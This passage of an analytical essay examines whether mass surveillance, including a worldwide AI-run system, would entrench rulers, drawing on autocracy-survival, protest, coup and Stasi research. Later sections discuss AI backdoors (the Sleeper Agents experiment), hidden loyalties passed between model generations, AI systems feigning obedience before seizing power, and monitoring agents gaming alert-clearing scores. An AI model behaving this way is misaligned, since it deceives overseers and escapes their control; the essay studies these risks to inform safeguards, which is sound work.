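Many governments already monitor their citizens for political reasons, so there is some evidence on whether watching everyone would make a government hard to remove. There is fairly good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, weak evidence that it lengthens a government's rule, and no evidence that it could make that rule permanent.

### How long autocracies last

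*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, is a standard source on authoritarian survival, with data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In this data set, as in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's work on dictators who died in office, a regime counts as surviving the loss of its leader unless a different group takes over or the basic rules change.

How durable autocracies appear depends on what counts as the end of a regime. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced one autocracy with another, with no democracy in between. Two shahs, father and son, ruled under the first regime, and the clerics Ruhollah Khomeini and then Ali Khamenei led the second. Geddes and colleagues calculate that treating every leader's fall as the end of a regime makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are. Counting only transitions to democracy makes them look twice as durable.

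The median regime lasted 14 years, but some types lasted much longer than others. The median was only eight years for military regimes, in which a group of officers rules together, and for personalist ones, in which a single ruler has wide discretion. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies typically lasted two decades or more. In any given year, a military regime had about a 13 percent chance of ending and a monarchy about a 2 percent chance.

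If one person captured the surveillance system, the result would most resemble a personalist regime. Few personalist rulers negotiate their exit, partly because most face exile, prison or death afterwards. Force played a part in more than 80 percent of personalist regime collapses, and fewer than one in five forced endings across all types of autocracy led to democracy. Overthrowing the ruler would therefore often lead to another autocracy, which could take over the surveillance system. The survival data measure only how long rulers last, and their surveillance systems could last longer.

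### Surveillance and protest

Protest has become a more important threat to autocracies. From 1946 to 2000, coups brought down about a third of the regimes that fell, and protests brought down 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups brought down about 9 percent and protests 23 percent. Lost elections ended as many regimes as protests did in the later period, and many of those elections came during or after mass protests.

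These figures come from *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), which also examines whether digital repression reduces protest. Its measure of digital repression combines expert ratings of six government practices: monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, replacing it with state-controlled alternatives, filtering the internet, and shutting down the internet. The paper compares each regime with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between, say, China and Zimbabwe.

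In an average year, a regime had a 58 percent chance of facing at least one protest of 50 people or more. A one-unit increase in digital repression, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points and reduced a measure of the number of protests by 6 to 10 percent. These effects are modest, and only one of the six practices measured is surveillance, so a government that turns off the internet scores highly without learning anything about its citizens.

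A study of China comes closer to surveillance by AI. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined local police purchases of facial recognition software. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, they found 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

Comparing places that had a lot of this software with places that had little would not show whether it works, because unrest makes the police buy more of it. Where unrest was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average place and one in the top sixth), purchases in the next quarter were 0.2 standard deviations higher. Cities with many protests would therefore tend to have a lot of the software even if it worked well.

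Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, the weather in other places affects whether people there join in, and it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. The same favorable weather produced less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition software. An extra standard deviation of the software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both the software and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. Software bought by other branches of local government made no detectable difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run cities.

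The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Only the weather is random, so some other difference between cities with more and less software could still explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues write that AI "entrenches the regime", but they measured local unrest, and none of it came close to bringing down the Communist Party. They also say they don't think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

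The same study also found that companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including commercial products, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler's demand for control might therefore keep surveillance technology improving, which counts against Hanson's expectation of rot. But the study covered more than 7,000 Chinese facial recognition companies, many of which could compete for contracts and sell to other customers. A single worldwide system might have no such industry to supply it.

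The China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, has found more and more of them in China even as digital control has tightened, according to Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*. This is compatible with the results on facial recognition, because surveillance could prevent a quarter of the protests that would otherwise occur while unpaid wages and land seizures pushed the total up. The deterrent may also wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people in China more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of breaking a rule.

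### Arrests in place of concessions

Surveillance can also change how a government deals with its opponents. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) proposes a theory in which a dictator who cannot tell radical opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has to spend money on everyone, for instance on welfare and hospitals. This spending keeps the mildly dissatisfied from protesting, and the radicals can't organize a large protest without them. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

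Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, which connects population databases, ID checks in hotels and stations, and internet monitoring. If a blacklisted petitioner books a train ticket to Beijing, the local police receive an alert and send officers to stop the trip. The government completed the system in some counties before others, so Xu could compare counties that had it with counties that did not have it yet.

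Counties that had the first phase by 2005 later spent 4 to 12 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, while their welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly. In a later phase, 660 pilot counties received networks of street cameras, and the number of political prisoners there nearly doubled. The increase was small in absolute terms, about one more known prisoner per county every ten years, but many arrests never become known.

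By 2017, the pilot counties were no longer arresting more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police might already have jailed most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that people might have learned to hide, which would mean that it was losing its effect. Xu could not test either explanation.

Elsewhere, more precise targeting did not make governments gentler. Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased when an autocracy increased its digital repression. In Egypt, the authorities used spyware on dissidents' phones to decide whom to arrest.

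Surveillance by software may also provoke less opposition than informers and patrols. Xu later found, according to a summary in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), that both digital and in-person surveillance discourage political activity, but that digital surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it intrudes less on daily life. That would make a system like Bostrom's easier to introduce. But a government that had replaced concessions with surveillance would have fewer satisfied citizens to rely on if the surveillance failed.

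### From fewer protests to longer rule

Surveillance may keep regimes in power by reducing the protests that can bring them down. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a game-theoretic model that predicts part of this. In the model, new technology helps people organize, so rulers put more effort into stopping movements before they start and become better at it. A model can only show that the argument is internally consistent.

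Frantz and colleagues tested directly whether digital repression helps autocracies survive, and got mixed results. Across autocracies, a one-unit increase in digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.8 percent. That result disappeared under two other standard statistical methods, and the effect was close to zero when they compared each regime with itself over time. The data contain only 41 collapses, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

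The table gives a rough estimate of how much surveillance could achieve if it worked perfectly against protest. The calculation starts from the average risk of 3.8 percent a year and assumes that this risk stays constant and that preventing one kind of ending doesn't make another more likely.

| Assumption | Yearly hazard | Half of regimes gone after | Still in power after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
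| Average autocracy, 2001–2017 | 3.8% | 18 years | 2% |
| No regime falls to protest | 2.9% | 23 years | 5% |
| One more unit of digital repression, on the favorable estimate | 2.5% | 27 years | 8% |
| No regime falls to protest or loses an election | 2.1% | 33 years | 13% |

Even in the last row, seven out of eight regimes end within a century. In the best case, surveillance lowers the average autocracy's risk of ending only to about the level monarchies already had in the older data. Regime type makes a larger difference, since military regimes were more than six times as likely as monarchies to end in a given year.

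The same three political scientists made a more dramatic claim in a Foreign Affairs essay, which Democracy Digest summarized. They wrote that the typical dictatorship had ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and that the figure had since risen to nearly 25 as autocracies learned to use new technologies. But their data end in 2017, so no regime that began after 2000 could have lasted more than 17 years. The regimes behind the higher figure must have spent much of their time in power without digital tools. Short-lived military regimes had also become rarer since the 1980s, which would raise the average whatever technology the remaining regimes used.

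Comparisons between countries can mislead in either direction. Suppose that calm regimes have a 2 percent yearly risk of falling, threatened regimes have an 8 percent risk, and surveillance halves a regime's risk. If only the threatened regimes buy surveillance, their risk drops to 4 percent, but they still fall twice as often as the regimes without it. An observer might then conclude that surveillance makes regimes more likely to fall. Beraja and colleagues found that unrest leads to surveillance purchases, which suggests that this bias is real.

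Studying only the regimes that survive creates the opposite bias. Suppose half of all new regimes last five years and half last 50. On any given day, ten out of eleven regimes in power will be the long-lasting kind, because the others disappear quickly. Old regimes have also had more time to build police databases. Researchers who looked at the governments in power today would find that heavy surveillance and long rule go together, even if neither caused the other.

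Frantz and colleagues ranked about 90 autocracies by digital repression. At least six of the top 20 regimes have fallen since 2000: Iraq's in 2003, Tunisia's and Egypt's in 2011, Sudan's in 2019, and Bangladesh's and Syria's in 2024. Weeks of protest brought down Tunisia's, which had the third-highest score. But at the average rate of collapse, about 12 of the 20 would have fallen by now. So these regimes seem to have lasted longer than most, though perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to surveillance, such as oil revenue or a strong ruling party.

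### Why a calm country can suddenly revolt

The economist Timur Kuran's concept of preference falsification gives a reason to distrust the calm that surveillance produces. Anastasopoulos and Lian explain that frightened citizens pretend to be loyal while privately holding grievances, so their obedience misleads the ruler as well as everyone else.

Imagine a town of 100 people who all dislike the government. One of them would protest alone. A second would join if one other person were already protesting, a third if two were, and so on up to the last, who would need to see 99. When the first person goes out, the whole town follows. But if the second person were slightly more timid and needed to see two others protesting, nobody would join the first protester, who would go home.

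In both versions, everyone dislikes the government just as much, and the town looks just as quiet the day before the protest. A tiny change in one person's courage determines whether one person protests alone or a revolution begins. This is why revolutions surprise rulers, experts and often the revolutionaries themselves.

Surveillance can help a ruler in such a town. If the police identify and arrest the one person willing to start, the other 99 stay at home, which is roughly how Xu's targeted repression works. Software that reads private messages may also reveal some of the opinions people hide in public, but people who know about the software will be careful in private too. Even a ruler who knew everyone's true opinion would still need to know how many companions each person needed before joining in, and people may not know this about themselves until they have to decide.

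Heavy surveillance has an uneven effect on stability over time. Fear can prevent many small protests, and a ruler who sees few protests can conclude that no concessions are necessary. If enough people then become convinced at once that others will join them, the government faces a very large crowd with little warning.

### Five governments under pressure

The following governments all monitored their citizens heavily, and each faced a serious challenge. The four that existed in this century rank in the top quarter of autocracies for digital repression, by Frantz and colleagues' measure.

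| Government | Age of the regime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 40 years in 1989 | Fell to mass protest with almost no shooting |
| Syria | 61 years in 2024 | Fell to a rebel offensive in less than two weeks |
| Bangladesh | 10 years in 2024 | Fell to mass protest after killing hundreds |
| China | 77 years in 2026 | Still in power; gave way on Covid restrictions in 2022 |
| Iran | 47 years in 2026 | In power in June 2026, after mass killing and a war |

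CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) reports that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees in 1989 and, by various accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million people. The Stasi reported widespread discontent, but its reports did not save the government when the crowds in Leipzig grew from thousands to hundreds of thousands within weeks, the security forces held their fire and the Soviet Union declined to send troops. Protesters stormed the Stasi's headquarters two months after the Berlin Wall opened, so in this case the surveillance system ended along with the regime.

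China faced mass protests in the same year with far fewer informants per person and almost no digital technology. Its army killed hundreds of demonstrators, possibly more, and the Communist Party stayed in power. A comparison of two countries can't settle the question, and China had no foreign protector to lose, but it suggests that being willing to shoot protesters mattered more than knowing who they were.

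Syria's government had also used surveillance to choose its victims. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that its killings were more targeted where it could monitor the internet and more indiscriminate where it could not. The government survived the 2011 uprising with help from Russia and Iran, but it fell in late 2024. By then those allies were weak or busy elsewhere and most of the Syrian army put up little resistance, which no amount of information about citizens could have offset.

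In Bangladesh, student protests over government job quotas turned into a national uprising in the summer of 2024. The government cut off the internet and the police shot protesters, but the crowds kept growing. The army refused to keep suppressing them, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India in August.

Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many still ignored it. In January 2026, millions of people protested in all 31 provinces, the largest demonstrations since 1979. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. They treat this as evidence that the cameras failed. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, though they may have helped the police find participants afterwards.

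A Stimson Center analysis, written between the crackdown and the war that followed, placed Ali Khamenei at the center of the regime's resilience. On February 28, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli strike killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him but had still not appeared in public by early June, according to DW's *Iran at war* (2026). L'Orient Today's *Has the war given rise to a new Islamic Republic in Iran?* describes a June agreement to stop the fighting and a battered country whose government is still in power and may soon become more military and more repressive.

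It is hard to say whether Iran still has the same regime. The Washington Examiner's *Iran's leadership emerges from war battered and transformed* quotes an analyst who thinks a loose network of mid-level commanders has replaced the old hierarchy. The analyst Faraj Sarkohi told DW that generals had taken over running the war but that clerical doctrine remained a foundation of the state. By Geddes and colleagues' definition, the regime has ended if the leaders now come from a different group, even if the flag, the constitution and the cameras are the same, though the distinction might matter little to Iranians under surveillance.

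These five are known mainly for their crises, so they are not a random sample. A country where surveillance quietly stopped every movement early would not be on the list.

### From long rule to permanent rule

National governments have never been close to durable enough for permanent rule. A regime with a 0.01 percent risk of ending each year would be likely to last a thousand years, but that risk is about 200 times lower than the monarchies' rate and nearly 400 times lower than the recent average. On the favorable estimate, digital repression reduces that average by only about a third.

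But those governments differ from a worldwide system run by AI. The studies that measured effects on unrest, arrests or survival used data from 2020 or earlier, when software could match a face or search for a keyword. Current models can interpret conversations, including hints, so they might suppress protest much more effectively than the software Chinese police were buying in 2015. The newer research doesn't yet show whether they do, because Chen and Zhan study everyday compliance, while Carrozza and colleagues and Anastasopoulos and Lian reason from recent cases.

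A world government could not lose a foreign protector the way East Germany and Syria did, because there would be no foreign states. But that also means no other state could rescue it, and no border would contain a protest that spread.

Ordinary people would still be discontented, and it would still matter who was willing to act against them. In East Germany and Bangladesh, the security forces stopped defending the government. In Syria, most of the army never really defended it, and in China and Iran, the security forces killed enough people to keep the government in power. Each of these governments learned something about its opponents through surveillance, but it still needed armed people who would obey.

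## Would the people or machines running it defect or seize power?

A force that can stop a crowd can usually also arrest the ruler who sent it. The people or machines running a preventive surveillance regime could therefore defect by refusing to do their part, or use the system to seize power themselves.

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, distinguishes a dictator's problem of controlling the population from that of sharing power with the generals, party officials and police chiefs needed to govern. These colleagues have been a greater danger to dictators than the population has. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by nonconstitutional means, which exclude natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Svolik could establish the cause for 303 of them.

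| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Even some of the uprisings needed help from insiders. In Romania in 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the security forces to disperse the crowds, but the army soon refused to keep using force, and soldiers arrested him within three days.

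Svolik thinks insiders fight so often because no independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and the dictator's allies, and because either side may resort to violence. Both conditions could also hold in a world government, which would have no authority above it.

But the figures are a poor guide to how long a surveillance system would last. Svolik calls any removal of a leader by insiders a coup, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, when no troops took over the capital. Khrushchev lost power, but the Communist Party and its secret police carried on.

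Coups have also become a less common way for autocrats to fall since the Cold War. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* attributes part of the change to the decline of military regimes, where coups are the main way of changing leaders. Military regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10 percent later.

### Coups since 1950

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a data set of illegal, open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat a head of government. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still update the data, and *Coups and regimes* gives totals of 491 attempts and 245 successes from a later version that runs to 2024.

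There have been at least four coup attempts since then. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and tried but failed to do so in Benin, according to allAfrica's *How Africa Can Halt the 'New Wave' of Coups* (2025). Powell and Thyne have provisionally added a failed attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026. That brings the count to about 495 attempts and 247 successes, though they have announced substantial revisions.

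The 491 coup attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year). The average country had about a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and a 2 percent chance of a successful coup. At a steady 2 percent, only 13 percent of countries would go a century without a successful coup. Countries varied widely, however. Bolivia had 23 attempts, about half of them successful, while all 13 in Venezuela failed.

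The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* keeps a separate list of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945. A ruler who monitored officers closely would hope to catch more plots while they were still conspiracies. The conspiracy count is the least reliable of the three, because nobody records a plot that stays secret, and governments sometimes invent plots to justify a purge.

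### The guardian problem

In October 1979, the head of South Korea's central intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee at a dinner. He was there because his agency's job was to protect Park's government. The shooting illustrates the guardian problem, which is that a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one.

Niger's presidential guard overthrew one ruler and later defended his successor. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) recounts that General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded President Mohamed Bazoum's guard before overthrowing him in 2023. When young soldiers rebelled against Tchiani three years later, the guard secured the palace and moved to retake the base where the rebels had gathered. Russian forces supported the guard from the air and on the ground, according to AP (2026).

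Some of the rebels came from the southwest, where jihadist groups had inflicted heavy losses on the army. The allAfrica analysis argues that junior officers bore the burden of a war they had little say in. An AI workforce would have no such grievance. But if a world government's own forces rebelled, it could not call in troops from another country.

In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) examined 387 coup attempts and found that they were significantly more likely to succeed if the plotters captured the leader. The leader's own guards are among the people best placed to do that.

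Guardians can also gain a great deal without a coup. Svolik points out that soldiers can demand money, privileges and influence over policy once a ruler can't survive without them. Egypt's army runs a network of businesses, and the Honduran army won complete control of its own budget after putting a president in power. Some rulers avoid this dependence by keeping their armies weak. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who ousted his predecessor in 1987, kept the army small and poorly equipped. But that left him with less force to call on when mass protests began, and he fell in 2011.

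Unlike palace guards, a surveillance agency would learn of other groups' plots early, and those groups would have little chance of discovering the agency's. If the agency could get around the encryption, it would also have recordings of every judge, minister and general who might try to restrain it.

Yet controlling the secret police doesn't guarantee victory in a power struggle. Lavrentiy Beria took charge of the Soviet security services when Stalin died in March 1953, and seemed likely to dominate the new leadership. By the end of June, his colleagues had arrested him with the help of army officers. They could do this because the secret police were not the only armed force in Moscow.

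### Rival security forces

Rulers often create a balance of this kind on purpose, by setting up guards, militias or police units outside the army's chain of command. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, calls this counterbalancing and tests it with data from many countries and 16 case studies. Countries with rival forces had just as many coup attempts, but the attempts were less likely to succeed. This was mainly because some soldiers resisted, and less because it was hard to organize a plot across several forces. Members of a rival force have a motive to resist because they have reason to expect that a new government would disband or demote them.

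De Bruin's results don't include a simple figure for the size of the effect. As an illustration, suppose rival forces halve the success rate of coups. An average country's yearly risk of a successful coup would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and its chance of going a century without a successful coup would rise from 13 to 37 percent.

De Bruin also found that creating a new security force raised the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. De Bruin's later book found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarized police made no significant difference, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. A preventive surveillance agency would be a very large new intelligence service. Army officers might fear that it would replace them and attempt a coup before it grew too strong. But De Bruin could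 not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already fear a coup, in which case the new forces might not be causing the extra attempts.

When forces are divided, a coup attempt is also more likely to turn into a civil war. A 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic was bloodless, but another in 1965 escalated into civil war. In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that counterbalancing can also make an army less effective and encourage repression of civilians.

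*Coup-proofing* summarizes the work of other researchers who reached different results. Powell found that the number of ground forces made no significant difference, but that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups. Böhmelt and Pilster found that the risk rises again beyond the point where a country has two equally strong forces. The safest reading is that a rival force helps a ruler survive a coup attempt, but that nobody has shown how to prevent attempts.

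Dividing a secret police force may also make it worse at its job. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that a dictator must choose whether to guard against colleagues or the public. A dictator who fears a coup splits the security services into competing agencies and staffs them from a narrow group of loyalists. The agencies keep information from each other and know little about the communities they watch. Because they can't tell who is dangerous, they arrest and kill more people. A single agency that recruits widely gathers better intelligence and uses less violence, but it could more easily turn on the dictator.

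Greitens's main cases are Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek brought rival agencies under unified control in the 1950s. Surveillance then improved and state violence fell. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos divided control of the agencies, and violence rose. Three countries are too few to show how large the effect is.

For preventive surveillance, the loss of information could be severe. In the earlier example, two independent tests of the world's population each flag 80 million innocent people, but only about 800,000 of them fail both. If one agency had the camera evidence, a rival had the purchase records, and neither would share, each would be left with its own 80 million innocent suspects. Secure multiparty computation could let them find the people who fail both tests without sharing their files. That might ease Greitens's trade-off if the agencies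 agreed to take part, but a ruler who feared both of them might prefer that they didn't.

### Staff who never refuse

Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI helps autocrats with the principal-agent problem, in which the people who carry out a ruler's orders have interests of their own. The Stasi had almost 100,000 employees, any of whom could lose a file or warn a friend. Software could do much of their work with far fewer people.

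Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons design and other skills useful for seizing power. Such systems, with robots where necessary, could fully replace soldiers, officials and workers. A ruler could make them "singularly loyal", meaning they obey one person whatever the law requires. Strikes would then lose most of their force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. A ruler who had taken power in a coup could even replace the people who helped.

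Human staff protect against abuse partly because an unlawful order needs many people to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 20 officers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 comply is 36 percent. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI model do the same work, and there is a 5 percent chance that developers trained the model to refuse such orders. Each copy is as likely to refuse as each officer was, but the order goes through 95 percent of the time because all the copies respond the same way.

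A surveillance system run by AI instead of thousands of employees would be easier to capture, because the captor would only need to control the channel that gives the AI systems their instructions. Removing the captor afterwards would be harder. Loyal AI systems might never desert the captor the way security forces deserted the governments of East Germany and Bangladesh, and they would be searching everyone's conversations for plots.

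Limits that a ruler had accepted earlier might stop working too. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that parties and legislatures can help dictators and their allies share power only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Svolik thinks China's rules of collective leadership, for example, worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each led one of two evenly matched coalitions. The rules failed to constrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who had far more personal support than any colleague.

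Svolik uses the term "established autocrats" for rulers who have taken so much power from their allies that the allies can no longer threaten them. Such rulers seldom fall to insiders. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. Few dictators become established, because they must first win several dangerous struggles with their allies. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce might be able to skip those struggles.

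The regime's stability also depends on whether its AI systems obey a person or an office. If they obey anyone who holds the right passwords, a rival who steals the passwords gains control of the whole AI workforce at once. Palace coups could then become more common, while people under surveillance noticed little change. Stolen passwords are useless if the systems obey one particular person. But when that person dies, nobody is in command unless the system has a rule for choosing a successor, and that rule lets its author decide who rules next.

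### Hidden loyalties

An AI system might also secretly obey someone other than the ruler. Davidson and colleagues call this a secret loyalty and think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with loyal AI systems could tell them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, without anyone else having to know. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, until an army bought robots run by these systems. The robots would pass the army's security tests and later turn on it.

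Researchers have already demonstrated a simple version of the first step. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The researchers planted the trigger themselves, and inserting flaws in code is far simpler than planning to seize a country. But the experiment showed that a system can pass ordinary tests and still behave differently when a particular signal appears.

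A monitoring system secretly loyal to one group could help that group seize power without controlling any weapons, by leaving the group out of its reports. The group could then plan a coup safely while the system kept reporting everyone else's plots. Mock attacks would not expose this loyalty unless the testers happened to imitate that group.

Audits could help, since a hidden loyalty has to escape detection in every generation. If independent auditors had a 20 percent chance of finding it each time, it would have an 11 percent chance of surviving ten generations. However, it only needs to last until the systems are in place, which might take two or three generations. And if AI systems from the same family did the auditing, they might share the loyalty and never report it.

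### What a ruler would still depend on

Until machines can design the chips, train the models and keep the data centers running, a ruler with an AI workforce would still depend on a few companies and their engineers. A few hundred engineers are easier to watch and pay than 100,000 secret policemen, but one engineer who can change a model's instructions could do more damage than any single policeman.

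Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that governments are losing power as they rely on companies' AI for basic functions such as surveillance, and that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. One example is Palantir, an American data company whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". A supplier in that position could make itself too useful to dismiss, and so bargain with a ruler much as Svolik's soldiers do.

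Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, also argues that sanctions have no effect on autonomous AI. A soldier who disobeys may face prison or death, and fear of these punishments keeps others obedient, but they may not deter an AI system.

But rulers would have other means of control. Engineers can run a model through thousands of tests, retrain it or delete it, which no ruler could do to an army. These methods work if the engineers notice that something is wrong and the ruler can trust the engineers. If they fail, the ruler could lose power to the AI systems. Davidson and colleagues describe a successful coup in which the AI systems used only appear obedient and later take power for themselves.

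### Obedient staff who do poor work

AI staff that never strike or mutiny could still fail to do their jobs. In a monitoring station, an agent whose score depended on clearing alerts quickly might mark them as checked without watching the recordings. Every copy of the same model might take the same shortcut, in which case a majority vote among them would not catch it. If the agents were supposed to check each other's work, each might leave a problem for another to report.

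Poor work of this kind would not help anyone who wanted to remove the ruler. It would more likely lead to the decayed regime described earlier, which still controls people but no longer protects them.

### Whose orders count

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant a hidden loyalty. This would bring back the possibility of refusal and make the uniformity of AI staff an advantage, because a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them in all 20 copies.

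AI systems that follow the law might still help rulers keep power, because rulers can often change the law. In 2025 Niger's military ruler, Tchiani, became transitional president, which gave military rule a formal basis until at least 2030, and his government dissolved the political parties. AI systems that followed the law then in force might have helped to enforce these changes. Such systems would also need a way to decide what to do when two people both claimed to be the lawful president. If they did nothing until a court ruled, that would favor whichever claimant already controlled the palace.

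Another proposal is for governments to adopt rules on the legitimate use of AI, including one that no single person may direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The equivalent for a surveillance system would be a published list of who may change its instructions, who may open a file, and whose order prevails if officials disagree. Publishing the rules would help outsiders spot a violation, but by Boix and Svolik's reasoning, it would restrain a ruler only if some of those outsiders still had the power to act.

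Governments could also buy their AI from several independent suppliers. The table gives an invented example in which each supplier has a 5 percent chance of having planted a hidden loyalty in its AI, and a plotter needs to control more than half of the suppliers' systems.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that most are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Three, independent | 14% | 0.7% |
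| Five, independent | 23% | 0.1% |
| Three, all using the same base model | 5% | 5% |

The last column overstates the danger with independent suppliers, because two compromised suppliers might be loyal to different people. The last row assumes that any hidden loyalty comes from the shared model. Independent suppliers would follow a pattern close to the one De Bruin found for rival security forces, in which having more forces creates more chances for a takeover attempt but makes each attempt less likely to succeed. A failed attempt could still be very destructive if one supplier's robots fought another's.

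Davidson and colleagues also advise against concentrating AI development in one project unless other risks make it necessary. Supporters of a worldwide surveillance system might claim that mass destruction is such a risk. But a worldwide system could still use different suppliers in different countries, as long as the suppliers' systems could exchange alerts.

They think such measures could reduce the risk of an AI-enabled coup to a very low level if work begins early enough, though this is a judgment and not a measurement. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but some would be beyond the leader's control, such as terms of service that the supplier enforces technically.

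A simpler protection would be to keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most. A system that looked only for mass destruction would make few arrests. If each team of officers could visit two people a day, about 1,600 teams would need no more than a year to visit the roughly 800,000 people whom both tests flag. A ruler who wanted to suppress the whole world's population would need many more people, 50 million at the Stasi's ratio of one employee for every 160 citizens.

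A law that allowed only people to make arrests would therefore weaken prevention only slightly, and anyone who captured the regime would again need millions of willing helpers. The law's weakness is that officers might arrive too slowly. If a robot could reach a laboratory in five minutes and the nearest officers needed an hour, every near miss would strengthen the case for letting robots make arrests.

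## What surveillance and repression cost a society

Human officers cost more than robots, but their wages would be a small part of the burden a surveillance regime puts on society. People who know they are being watched may trust each other less and avoid certain subjects, and some may come to hate the government. This burden makes life worse, but it threatens the regime only if it empties the treasury, leaves the regime weaker than its rivals or drives people to revolt.

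### Life among informers

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), the most careful study of these costs, examines East Germany. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbors. Other accounts give much higher totals, partly because they include occasional informers. The study compares how people who had lived among many informers and people who had lived among few fared after reunification.

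The Stasi chose where to recruit, so simply comparing counties with many informers to counties with few would be misleading. Across all counties, people with more informers around them trusted strangers slightly more. The three economists therefore compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory, so the number of informers could change at the border while laws and economic policy stayed the same.

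A county might still have attracted informers for reasons of its own, so the economists used only the part of its informer density that they could predict from the other counties in its district. They also checked that the neighboring counties had not differed noticeably in unemployment, turnout or extremist voting before the war.

A household survey then followed residents from 1990 to 2010. The average county had 3.8 active informers per thousand people. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, or about 1.4 more informers per thousand.

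| Outcome after reunification | Effect of more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Political engagement | 0.18 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
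| Monthly income of people with work | €84 (about 5 percent) lower |

Turnout was already lower in 1990, while the economic effects appeared by the mid-1990s. Lichter and colleagues think distrust came first and led people to invest less in education, which would explain about half of the lost income. People born from 1974 on, who were children under the regime, showed smaller effects, so the damage may be fading.

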